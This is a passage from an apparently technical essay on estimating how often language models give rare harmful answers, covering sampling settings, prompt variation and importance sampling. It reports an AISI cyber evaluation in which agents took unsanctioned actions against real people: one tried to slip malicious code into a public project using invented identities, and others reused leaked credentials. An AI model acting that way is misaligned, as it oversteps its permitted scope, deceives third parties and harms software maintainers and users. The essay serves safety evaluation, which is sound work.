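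These calculations only work if the evaluator counts the right units. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a test set for a medical triage classifier with 17,942 rows, all generated from nine sentences by varying details such as the greeting and the time expression. An automatic check that counts sentences instead of rows returned no verdict on it. As evidence of how the classifier would handle new sentences, the set is much closer to nine observations than to 17,942.

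Published safety results can mix units in ways that are harder to notice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. The card reports four cases, out of 328 prompts, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This suggests a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a case means a prompt with at least one harmful response, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. A user who sends one prompt and receives one response would want to know the rate per response.

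Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports a more recent example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models in late July 2026. The agents had live internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to get the code approved.

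Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. There were 19 such actions in total, or 0.16 per run, but that is an average count, not the probability that a run goes wrong. The two are easy to confuse. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) uses "scenarios" for both the 10 runs and the 19 actions.

Even the 8.2% figure is hard to interpret, because it pools models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. If each run tested a single model, Sol's actions came from one or two of the ten runs, and Mythos 5's came from the other eight or nine. If each model also had the same number of runs, Mythos 5 would have taken such actions in about half of its runs.

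The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left account credentials on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and agents in later runs found and used them. If the 122 runs had been independent and shared a single rate, the 95% interval for that rate would be roughly 4% to 15%. Neither condition holds, so the interval has no clear meaning.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports AISI's caution that it saw a small number of events under specific conditions unlike real use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block malicious activity. The runs show that unsanctioned behaviour is possible, but a single occurrence would have been enough to show that. All 122 runs used the same evaluation, on an existing test network and a newly built one, so they are closer to one or two observations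 for estimating how often agents act this way across other tasks.

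## Can more varied outputs be drawn without changing what is measured?

Drawing more varied outputs usually changes what is measured. Evaluators can get more varied answers by changing the decoding settings, the prompt or the model, but the elicitation probability p(x) depends on all three. The new samples therefore estimate the behaviour's rate under the new conditions, which can be many times higher or lower than the original rate.

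### Temperature and truncation

A temperature T changes each token probability p to

p_T ∝ p^(1/T).

Suppose a model at temperature 1 is choosing between a token that begins a refusal, with probability 0.999, and a token that begins a harmful answer, with probability 0.001. The harmful token's probability rises to about 0.031 at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.00005 at temperature 0.7. If a developer deploys the model at 0.7 and an evaluator tests it at 2, the evaluator will overestimate the rate of harmful answers by a factor of about 600.

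No fixed factor converts the rate at one temperature into the rate at another, because the change depends on how probability is spread over the other tokens. For example, if a token has probability 0.001 and 999 other tokens share the rest equally, changing the temperature has no effect. Recovering the original rate from draws at a different temperature requires reweighting each draw using its probability at both temperatures.

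Truncation can remove the behaviour being measured. The Olmo experiment used top-p sampling, a form of truncation that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a set total probability, in this case 95%. If a refusal token has probability 0.96, it reaches the cutoff alone, and a harmful token with the remaining 0.04 drops to zero. If the refusal token has probability 0.94, both tokens stay and the harmful one keeps its 0.06. Two prompts with similar risks under plain sampling can therefore have very different risks under truncation.

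*Leak@k* (2025) found a large effect of this kind in tests of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information. After an unlearning method called RMU, repeated sampling at temperature 0.2 with top-p 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, recovered almost no hazardous knowledge. At temperature 1 without truncation, leakage clearly increased with the number of samples. With another method, NPO, accuracy stayed at 26% regardless of the settings or number of samples, so the effect of decoding also depends on the model.

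High temperatures can also change how a refusal develops after the first token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that features associated with refusal in Qwen2.5-7B were active less often in the first few tokens of an answer at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, while comparison features did not change. Once sampling picks an unusual opening, the model continues from text it would rarely have written at its normal settings.

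An evaluation should therefore use the deployed decoding settings, or state that it estimates a rate under different ones. If users can choose the temperature, there is no single deployed setting, and the evaluation should estimate p(x) separately for each temperature of interest.

### Why higher temperatures produce nonsense

Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose the refusal token has probability 0.998, the harmful token has 0.001, and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally.

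| Temperature | Refusal token | Harmful token | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.00004% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 67.8% | 0.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.3% | 90.7% |

As the temperature rises, the harmful token becomes more likely at first and then less likely, because the nonsense tokens together take a growing share of the probability. Each of them is still very improbable at T = 2, but there are 100,000 of them.

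Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in 14 language models. They call a token valid if it can lead to at least one acceptable answer, and they define two properties that a model would ideally have:

- Order calibration means that every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- Shape calibration means that a token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. If a model picks a US state at random and "New" is a single token, it should have probability 4/50, because four states begin with it.

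If order calibration fails, any cutoff that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must exclude some valid tokens or include some invalid ones. If shape calibration fails, a few valid answers dominate even when all the valid tokens rank first.

To test order calibration, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced a model to use each of many candidate tokens in turn, let it finish the answer greedily, and had another model score the result out of 10. In one test, where the story began with "In", the 43rd-ranked token produced "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards", which scored 8. The 201st token led to a story set in "Obsidian City" that scored 10, the 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and scored 7, and the 42,273rd led to another story that scored 10. With the threshold for validity set at 9, valid and invalid tokens are thoroughly mixed in the ranking.

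Some of this mixing may come from the judge. Its verdicts matched human labels on only 81% of 100 test answers, and errors at that rate would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. Tasks with known answers give clearer evidence. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a random US state, a cutoff set using the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, achieved full validity and full diversity. So the valid tokens ranked first, and standard cutoffs failed because they are set without information about where the valid tokens end. But when models had to produce random numbers that met a condition on their sum, even a cutoff set this way fell short, so order calibration failed there.

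These losses multiply over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the actual number. They assume that token probabilities fall geometrically with rank, and prove that as validity approaches 100%, each step with more than one valid token at least halves the maximum diversity. After ten such steps, diversity is at most about 0.1%. They describe the geometric assumption as a convenient approximation, so the exact factor may not apply to real models.

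High temperature is an inefficient way for an evaluator to look for a coherent harmful answer, because much of the added variety may be garbled text. The judge's error rates may also differ between garbled text and ordinary answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes changing the prompt instead. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for a single joke. The paper argues that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but that the most typical response to this request is a varied list. The table shows average diversity across the models tested, measured as mean embedding distance in per cent.

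| What the prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Several answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for probabilities produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of the ordinary prompt. Asking for several answers alone accounts for 59% of the gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes.

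Variety within a list also doesn't guarantee variety between lists. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times out of 100 and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it named California five times and covered 20 states. Each call produced 20 answers, so 100 answers would take five calls. Five identical lists of 20 different states, each including California, would give the same counts.

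The share of harmful answers in such a list does not estimate p(x), as with any answers generated in a single response. The stated probabilities do not estimate it either, unless someone shows that they match the model's sampling frequencies. The model writes them as text, and they need not match its token probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes the calibration test in the verbalized sampling paper as comparing the stated probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a body of text, not with how often the model gives that answer.

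In other experiments, stated and sampled probabilities differed widely. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o was told to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3. An evaluator relying on that description would expect B in 30% of calls, but the rule of three puts the true rate below 1.5%.

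*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared stated and sampled distributions for a choice among 300 airports. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.64 at temperature 0.2 and still 0.61 at temperature 1. The paper interprets the stated distribution as the model's beliefs and calls the sampled one degenerate. But the sampled distribution is the right one for finding out what the model will do, even if it is narrow.

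Stated distributions can still be the better choice for estimates about people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human data when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled from them. Models built to simulate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones.

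Verbalized sampling may also help evaluators find rare answers. A prompt can ask for responses with probabilities below 0.001, for example, and the paper reports that diversity increases as this threshold falls. A harmful answer found this way shows that the model can write it when given that prompt. But checking whether its probability under the original prompt is, say, one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of ordinary draws, or a calculation from the model's token probabilities.

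### Varying the prompt

Another way to get more varied outputs is to change the prompt for each draw and keep the decoding settings fixed. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this on simulated survey respondents. Each call used a randomly chosen combination of one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three placements of the respondent's description in the prompt, for 36 possible combinations.

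This increased the entropy of repeated answers for the same respondent by 0.417 nats, compared with 0.069 for raising the temperature to 1.5. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. The combined answers also moved closer to those of real survey respondents. The total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

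For a rare behaviour, draws from varied prompts give a valid estimate of an average rate. If the evaluator picks wording j with probability qⱼ, and that wording has elicitation probability pⱼ, the average result estimates

μ_test = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

The rate for users uses wⱼ, the share of users who choose each wording, in place of qⱼ. Suppose one of 36 wordings produces a harmful answer 9% of the time and the others never do. Testing all 36 equally often gives an average rate of 0.25%. The rate for users is 0.009% if one user in 1,000 chooses the risky wording, but 4.5% if half of users do. Drawing more outputs from the same mixture of prompts would not reduce the difference between the test average and the rate for users.

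If users choose only among the tested wordings, their rate can be at most 36 times the average in this test, because no wording has a share above 100%. This limit doesn't apply to wordings that the test leaves out, which could matter a great deal, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude.

Evaluators who know how common each kind of prompt is among users can estimate the behaviour's rate on each kind separately and weight the results by those frequencies. Sampling prompts directly from user logs applies these weights automatically.

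### Retraining the model

Developers can also change the model's probabilities directly. Skobelev and colleagues showed that enough fine-tuning on real survey answers can bring a model's diversity close to that of the people surveyed. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to sample from distributions described in its prompt. Before this training, given a prompt describing a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model assigned heads a probability of 0.678.

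Their method draws 64 answers to a prompt and rewards each answer by

2 × (target probability − frequency among the other 63 answers).

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and the model gives A 63 times and B once. The B gets a reward of +0.6 and each A gets about −0.57, so training makes B more likely. The table compares this method with others on 100 distributions from families that did not appear in training. The error is the median total variation distance from the target, minus the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge and IFEval tests instruction following.

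| Method | Sampling error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with this reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Even the best temperature, chosen with knowledge of the target, removed only 19% of the error, because temperature can only sharpen or flatten probabilities that are already wrong. Reinforcement learning removed 36% and barely changed the two capability scores. A separate training run on opinion questions and draws from an urn removed a larger share of the error on its own tasks, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

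Even the better method can leave rare outcomes too likely. After training, the coin's probability of heads was 0.041, far below 0.678 but still eight times the target. Arabi and colleagues also analysed a simpler reward that records only whether an outcome is too common or too rare. With groups of 64, training on this reward raises the probability of an outcome with a target of 0.001 until it reaches about 0.011. Training can therefore make a model's common answers suitably varied but leave rare ones about ten times as likely as intended.

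Retraining also produces a different model, and neither MMLU nor IFEval measures whether it still refuses harmful requests. Even if the retrained model is close to the original, its rate of rare behaviours can be very different. If the total variation distance between the two models' answers to a prompt is 0.01, p(x) can differ by up to 0.01, which is enough to raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to about 1%. Even 10,000 draws from the original model without a harmful answer could not rule out such a rate in the retrained one.

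## How can a probability too small to observe be estimated?

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate the probability of a very rare event. The evaluator samples from a second distribution in which the event is common, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change. With language models, this can cut the number of samples needed by a factor of ten or more. But the estimate covers only the kinds of rare answer that the second distribution produces reasonably often.

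### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose p(x) = 10⁻⁴ and an evaluator takes 500 draws. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − 10⁻⁴)^500, or 95%. In the other 5% of tests, the behaviour usually appears once, which gives an estimate of 1/500 = 0.002. The estimate is therefore either zero or at least 20 times too high.

Estimating p(x) with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100/p(x) plain draws, which is a million when p(x) is 10⁻⁴ and ten billion when it is 10⁻⁸.

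### Sampling from another distribution

Write P(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to the prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

p(x) = Σ P(y) h(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Let Q(y) be the probability of y under the proposal, the distribution that the evaluator will sample from instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) gives

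p(x) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

The right-hand side is the average of w(y)h(y) over answers drawn from the proposal, where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the weight. The evaluator draws n answers from the proposal, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p(x) for any n, as long as Q(y) is above zero for every harmful answer the original model can give.

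For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the proposal gives it with probability 0.5. The weight of that answer is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws from the proposal will be that answer, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is 4.5% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need about five million draws to be as precise.

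The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ P(y)²h(y)/Q(y) − p(x)²].

The variance of the estimate is smallest when Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/p(x), which means that the proposal gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight is then P(y)/Q(y) = p(x), so a single draw gives p(x) exactly. No one can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown p(x), and sampling from it requires a way to produce only the original model's harmful answers. But it shows that a good proposal should give harmful answers often, and in roughly the same proportions as the original model.

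The second requirement is hard to meet for long answers. An answer's weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 2% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 52, and if each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.018. Small differences between the two models can therefore make some answers count thousands of times as much as others.

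### Ten to twenty times fewer draws

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five models and the 313 StrongREJECT queries. For each model and query, they drew 1,000 answers from a proposal distribution, which was a version of the model more prone to harmful answers. The resulting estimates generally agreed with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 plain draws from the original model. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and they report that 500 draws are enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

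They also tested two forms of misalignment, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (such as describing the mating habits of a made-up species of octopus), on questions that do not ask for anything harmful. For each trait they used 20 questions and two models, with a larger model as the judge. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

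A proposal more prone to harm yields more harmful answers, but its probabilities also differ more from the original model's, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore compared a range of candidates on 10% of the StrongREJECT queries to find the one closest to the ideal proposal, then used it for every query. With 500 draws per query, its error was lower on every model than that of the alternatives they tried.

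Using fewer draws per prompt could help most when estimating the average rate μ. The same total number of draws would cover 6,260 prompts at 500 draws each instead of 313 at 10,000 each. Adding prompts reduces a part of the error that more draws on the same prompts cannot reduce.

### What 10,000 plain draws can check

When p(x) = 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain draws contain only one harmful answer on average, so the reference is as uncertain as the estimates it is supposed to check. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the reference probably affects the comparison for queries with very low probabilities.

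They also left out every query for which the plain draws contained no harmful answer, which for Olmo-3-7B was 257 of the 313 queries. This can make the estimator look worse than it is. A query with p(x) = 10⁻⁵ has a 9.5% chance of staying in the comparison. If it stays, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, so a correct estimate will look at least ten times too low. The exclusion can also hide serious errors. If importance sampling gave an estimate of 0.01 for a query with no harmful answers in 10,000 plain draws, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong, but the comparison would not include it.

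The treatment of zeros also affects the comparison with small plain samples. Angell and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between each estimate and the reference, and raised any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to that floor. If a small plain sample gives zero where the reference is 10⁻³, the error counts as a thousandfold, but a floor of 10⁻⁸ would make it a hundred-thousandfold. Importance sampling has the real advantage of often giving a usable number where plain sampling gives zero, but the size of the measured gap depends partly on the choice of floor.

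Plain sampling could not feasibly confirm the smallest estimates. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹², or one in 200 billion plain draws. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same query was zero, which is what importance sampling, like plain sampling, returns if none of its draws is harmful.

High estimates are much easier to check. Angell and colleagues tested 100 queries, each with 25 rewordings written by another model. For each query, they drew 100 plain answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the estimator can find risky wordings, even if its smallest estimates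 are inaccurate.

Angell and colleagues' version of the method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. They tested it only on single prompts and on models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They explain how to extend it to reasoning models, but the weight would then include the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, so small differences between the two models would multiply over many more tokens.

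Errors by the judge can distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. In the earlier example, a refusal has probability 0.9999 under the original model and 0.5 under the proposal, so its weight is about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 draws, that error adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true probability. On average, false alarms add the same amount as in plain sampling, but here a single one can add more than all 250 harmful answers combined. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having people read the flagged answers with the largest weights.

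### When the input is random and the output is not

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a related problem in which the randomness comes from the input. They estimate the probability that the model outputs a particular token next under greedy decoding, given an input drawn at random from a specified distribution. Here p(x) is either 0 or 1 for every input, so the quantity to estimate is the average rate μ, and repeated draws on one input give no new information.

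They used three small models with one, two and four layers (current models have dozens), and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. They measured token probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and for nearly every combination of model and distribution they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce a target of probability 10⁻⁵ in only about half of the tests, and one of probability 10⁻⁹ almost never.

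One family of methods uses importance sampling over inputs. The simpler version treats each input position separately and samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the model's score for the target token. The other version takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other family, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its output) on ordinary inputs and uses them to estimate how often more extreme values would occur. It does not need to find an input that produces the target. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

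A more elaborate version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over four billion artificial activation vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. If both parts contribute equally to the rare output, the method needs roughly 1/√μ inputs instead of 1/μ, or about 32,000 instead of a billion when μ = 10⁻⁹. However, it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

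Wu and Hilton scored each method with the Itakura–Saito loss. If t is the true probability and e the estimate, the loss is

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
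| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row represents plain sampling, which gives almost no information at these probabilities. Both versions of importance sampling did better on average than either form of extrapolation. The random walk did better in the largest model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to stronger interactions between tokens. Even so, its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low.

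Importance sampling over inputs depends on finding at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is practically impossible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. No known search will find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling will return zero. Treating the output as random, however, gives a good estimate of the probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for cases like this, even though it gave worse results than importance sampling.

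### How scoring changes the ranking

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling sometimes gives zero. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each estimate e into a × e^c + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss. The constant b turns zeros into small positive numbers. They scored each token using a fit to the other tokens, which guards against overfitting, but the fit still uses the true probabilities of those other tokens.

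Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator in practice would not have these true probabilities, since they are what the evaluator is trying to estimate. The earlier scores measure how informative a method's output is after calibration against known answers, not how accurate the original estimate is.

To score the original estimates, Parulekar and Liu define a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability t and an estimate e, it is the integral

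∫ (s − t)/(s + ε)^α ds, from s = t to s = e,

multiplied by t^(α − 2) so that the same relative error costs about the same at any rarity. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, being ten times too high or ten times too low costs about 3 either way. At α = 2, the loss is close to Itakura–Saito and underestimates cost more. For any α and any positive ε, the lowest loss comes from giving the true probability.

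They also propose a new estimator, based on a technique called multilevel splitting. A tiny probability can be written as a product of larger ones. For example, 10⁻⁹ is roughly 0.4 multiplied by itself 23 times. The method works with a population of 2,000 activation vectors and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It then repeats three steps:

1. It sets a threshold that about 40% of the population passes, and records the exact share.
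2. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. It moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.

Once the threshold reaches the level at which the model outputs the target, multiplying the recorded shares gives the estimate. The random moves must follow a distribution of activations, which Parulekar and Liu fit to ordinary inputs.

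They tested it on the same three models and eight input distributions. The table gives the average losses at α = 1.5.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 455.9 | 453.0 | 380.2 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225.3 | 443.0 | 706.7 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

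Importance sampling now ranks last, mostly because it sometimes gives estimates of zero. At α = 1.5, an estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁷ receives a penalty of about 330, a hundred times the penalty for a tenfold error. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the code for recombining activations, which improved that method.

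At α = 2, recombination beats multilevel splitting in all three models. In the four-layer model, the average loss is 857 for recombination and 4,547 for splitting. Recombination tends to overestimate, which this loss penalises only lightly, while splitting sometimes severely underestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on whether missing a real risk is worse than raising a false alarm. This is sensible advice, but the averages are a poor guide to typical accuracy. At α = 2, a single estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁷ produces a loss of about 300,000, so a few such failures can dominate a method's average.

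The reference values are also uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, multilevel splitting no longer consistently outperformed recombination at α = 1.5. Multilevel splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run.

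Splitting avoids the search for inputs, but its results depend on the assumed distribution of activations. In a test with 12 target tokens and hexadecimal inputs, 11 of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low when the method assumed a normal distribution. Only one was that low with the distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose, which makes extreme values more likely.

These rankings don't show how well importance sampling works for harmful answers from a chat model. As Parulekar and Liu point out, Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a complete answer to a fixed prompt is of a certain kind, and many different answers can qualify. Finding one of them is generally easier than finding the rare input that produces a particular token. But with so many possible answers, a proposal can produce plenty of harmful ones and still miss many of those that the original model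 gives.

### A proposal that misses one kind of harm

Suppose a model can respond harmfully to a request either by complying straight away or by beginning with a refusal and then giving the instructions anyway. Each kind of answer has probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so p(x) = 10⁻⁴. Half the answers drawn from the evaluator's proposal are of the first kind, but only one in a million is of the second. For simplicity, assume all answers of the same kind have the same weight.

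| Kind of answer | Original model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, complies straight away | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Harmful, after an initial refusal | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.499999 | about 2 |

In 500 draws from the proposal, the second kind has a 0.05% chance of appearing, so almost every test will contain about 250 harmful answers of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate will be about 250 × 0.0001/500 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. The standard error calculated from the draws will be about 4.5% of the estimate, giving a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, far below the true value.

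The estimator is still unbiased, but that only describes its average over many tests, which is little help to an evaluator who runs one. In about one test in 2,000, the second kind will appear, and its weight of 50 will add 50/500 = 0.1 to the estimate, making it about a thousand times too high. Averaged over all tests, this adds 0.0005 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, exactly the missing half. The true standard error is about 0.0022, a thousand times the one the evaluator would normally calculate.

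The proposal's harmful answers cover a narrower range than the original model's, which can happen even if the proposal has thousands of ways to word immediate compliance.

A comparison with 10,000 plain draws on the same prompt would probably not reveal the error. The draws would contain an average of one harmful answer if p(x) = 10⁻⁴, and 0.5 if p(x) = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Pooling prompts would help. If the estimator missed half the risk on each of 200 such prompts, the plain draws would contain about 200 harmful answers, while the estimates would predict about 100. The total would have to include prompts whose plain draws contained no harmful answers, which Angell and colleagues left out of their comparison.

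### What the weights can and cannot reveal

Evaluators who use importance sampling often check whether a few large weights dominate the estimate. One measure is an effective sample size calculated from the weights of the harmful answers:

(Σ w)²/Σ w².

The effective sample size equals m if m harmful answers have equal weights, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others combined. A related check is the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight. Both can show that a proposal produces some answers too rarely, once its draws include a few of them. Angell and colleagues do not report either.

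In the example, a typical test passes both checks. All 250 harmful answers have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 250 and the largest share is 0.4%. If the second kind appears, which happens in one test in 2,000, the effective sample size drops to 1.001. The checks therefore detect the problem only in those rare tests.

Another check uses the weights of all the answers, including harmless ones. Their average should be close to 1, because their expected value, Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), is the sum of the original model's probabilities. An average well below 1 would suggest that the proposal rarely gives answers that make up a large part of the original model's distribution. This check can't detect the missing kind of answer here, because that kind makes up only 0.00005 of the distribution, while the average weight of 500 draws has a standard error of about 0.045, some 900 times larger.

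No diagnostic that uses only these draws can solve the problem. If answers of the second kind were harmless and nothing else changed, the proposal would produce the same draws with the same weights, and the judge would give the same verdicts unless an answer of the second kind appeared. But p(x) would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴.

### Looking for the missing kinds

To detect the fault, the evaluator can collect harmful answers by plain sampling from the original model and calculate each one's probability under the proposal. An answer of the second kind will have a weight of 50 instead of 0.0001, which makes the fault obvious. Ten harmful answers from the original model would include at least one of the second kind 99.9% of the time.

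At a rate of one in 10,000, finding ten harmful answers takes about 100,000 plain draws, but evaluators can pool answers from several prompts, including ones where harmful answers are more common. In the brute-force experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about 232 queries, so they already have enough harmful answers for this check on at least one model.

Once evaluators know about a missing kind, they can add a second proposal that produces it. Suppose it gives this second kind of harmful answer half the time and almost never gives the first. Drawing from each proposal with equal probability gives each kind a probability of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.0002. With five hundred draws, the estimate of the full p(x) of 10⁻⁴ then has a standard error of about 4.5%. This works only for kinds that someone has found or thought of. Choosing the proposal automatically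 has the same limitation. The procedure that Angell and colleagues used scores candidate proposals on the harmful answers those candidates produce, so a kind that none of them produces cannot affect the choice.

They also made sure every answer possible under the original model stays possible under the proposal. This satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate, but the proposal in the example, with its one-in-a-million chance, satisfies it too. A stronger precaution is to take a fixed share of the draws from the original model itself. If that share is 10% and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, so a single answer can no longer add 0.1 to an estimate based on 500 draws. However, the second kind would still appear in only about 0.3% of such tests.

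Evaluators still need plain draws to put an upper limit on the probability of kinds of harm that no one has thought of. Suppose 10,000 draws from the original model contain no harmful answer of a kind that the proposal rarely gives. By the rule of three, the total probability of all such kinds is below 3 × 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the upper end of the importance-sampling interval, 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, gives a limit on p(x) of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. The plain draws alone would give a slightly lower limit, 3 × 10⁻⁴, if they contained no harmful answers at all. Importance sampling can lower the limit only if evaluators have good reason to believe that the proposal covers nearly every way the model could cause harm.

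## Can a small test predict the worst case among many more queries?

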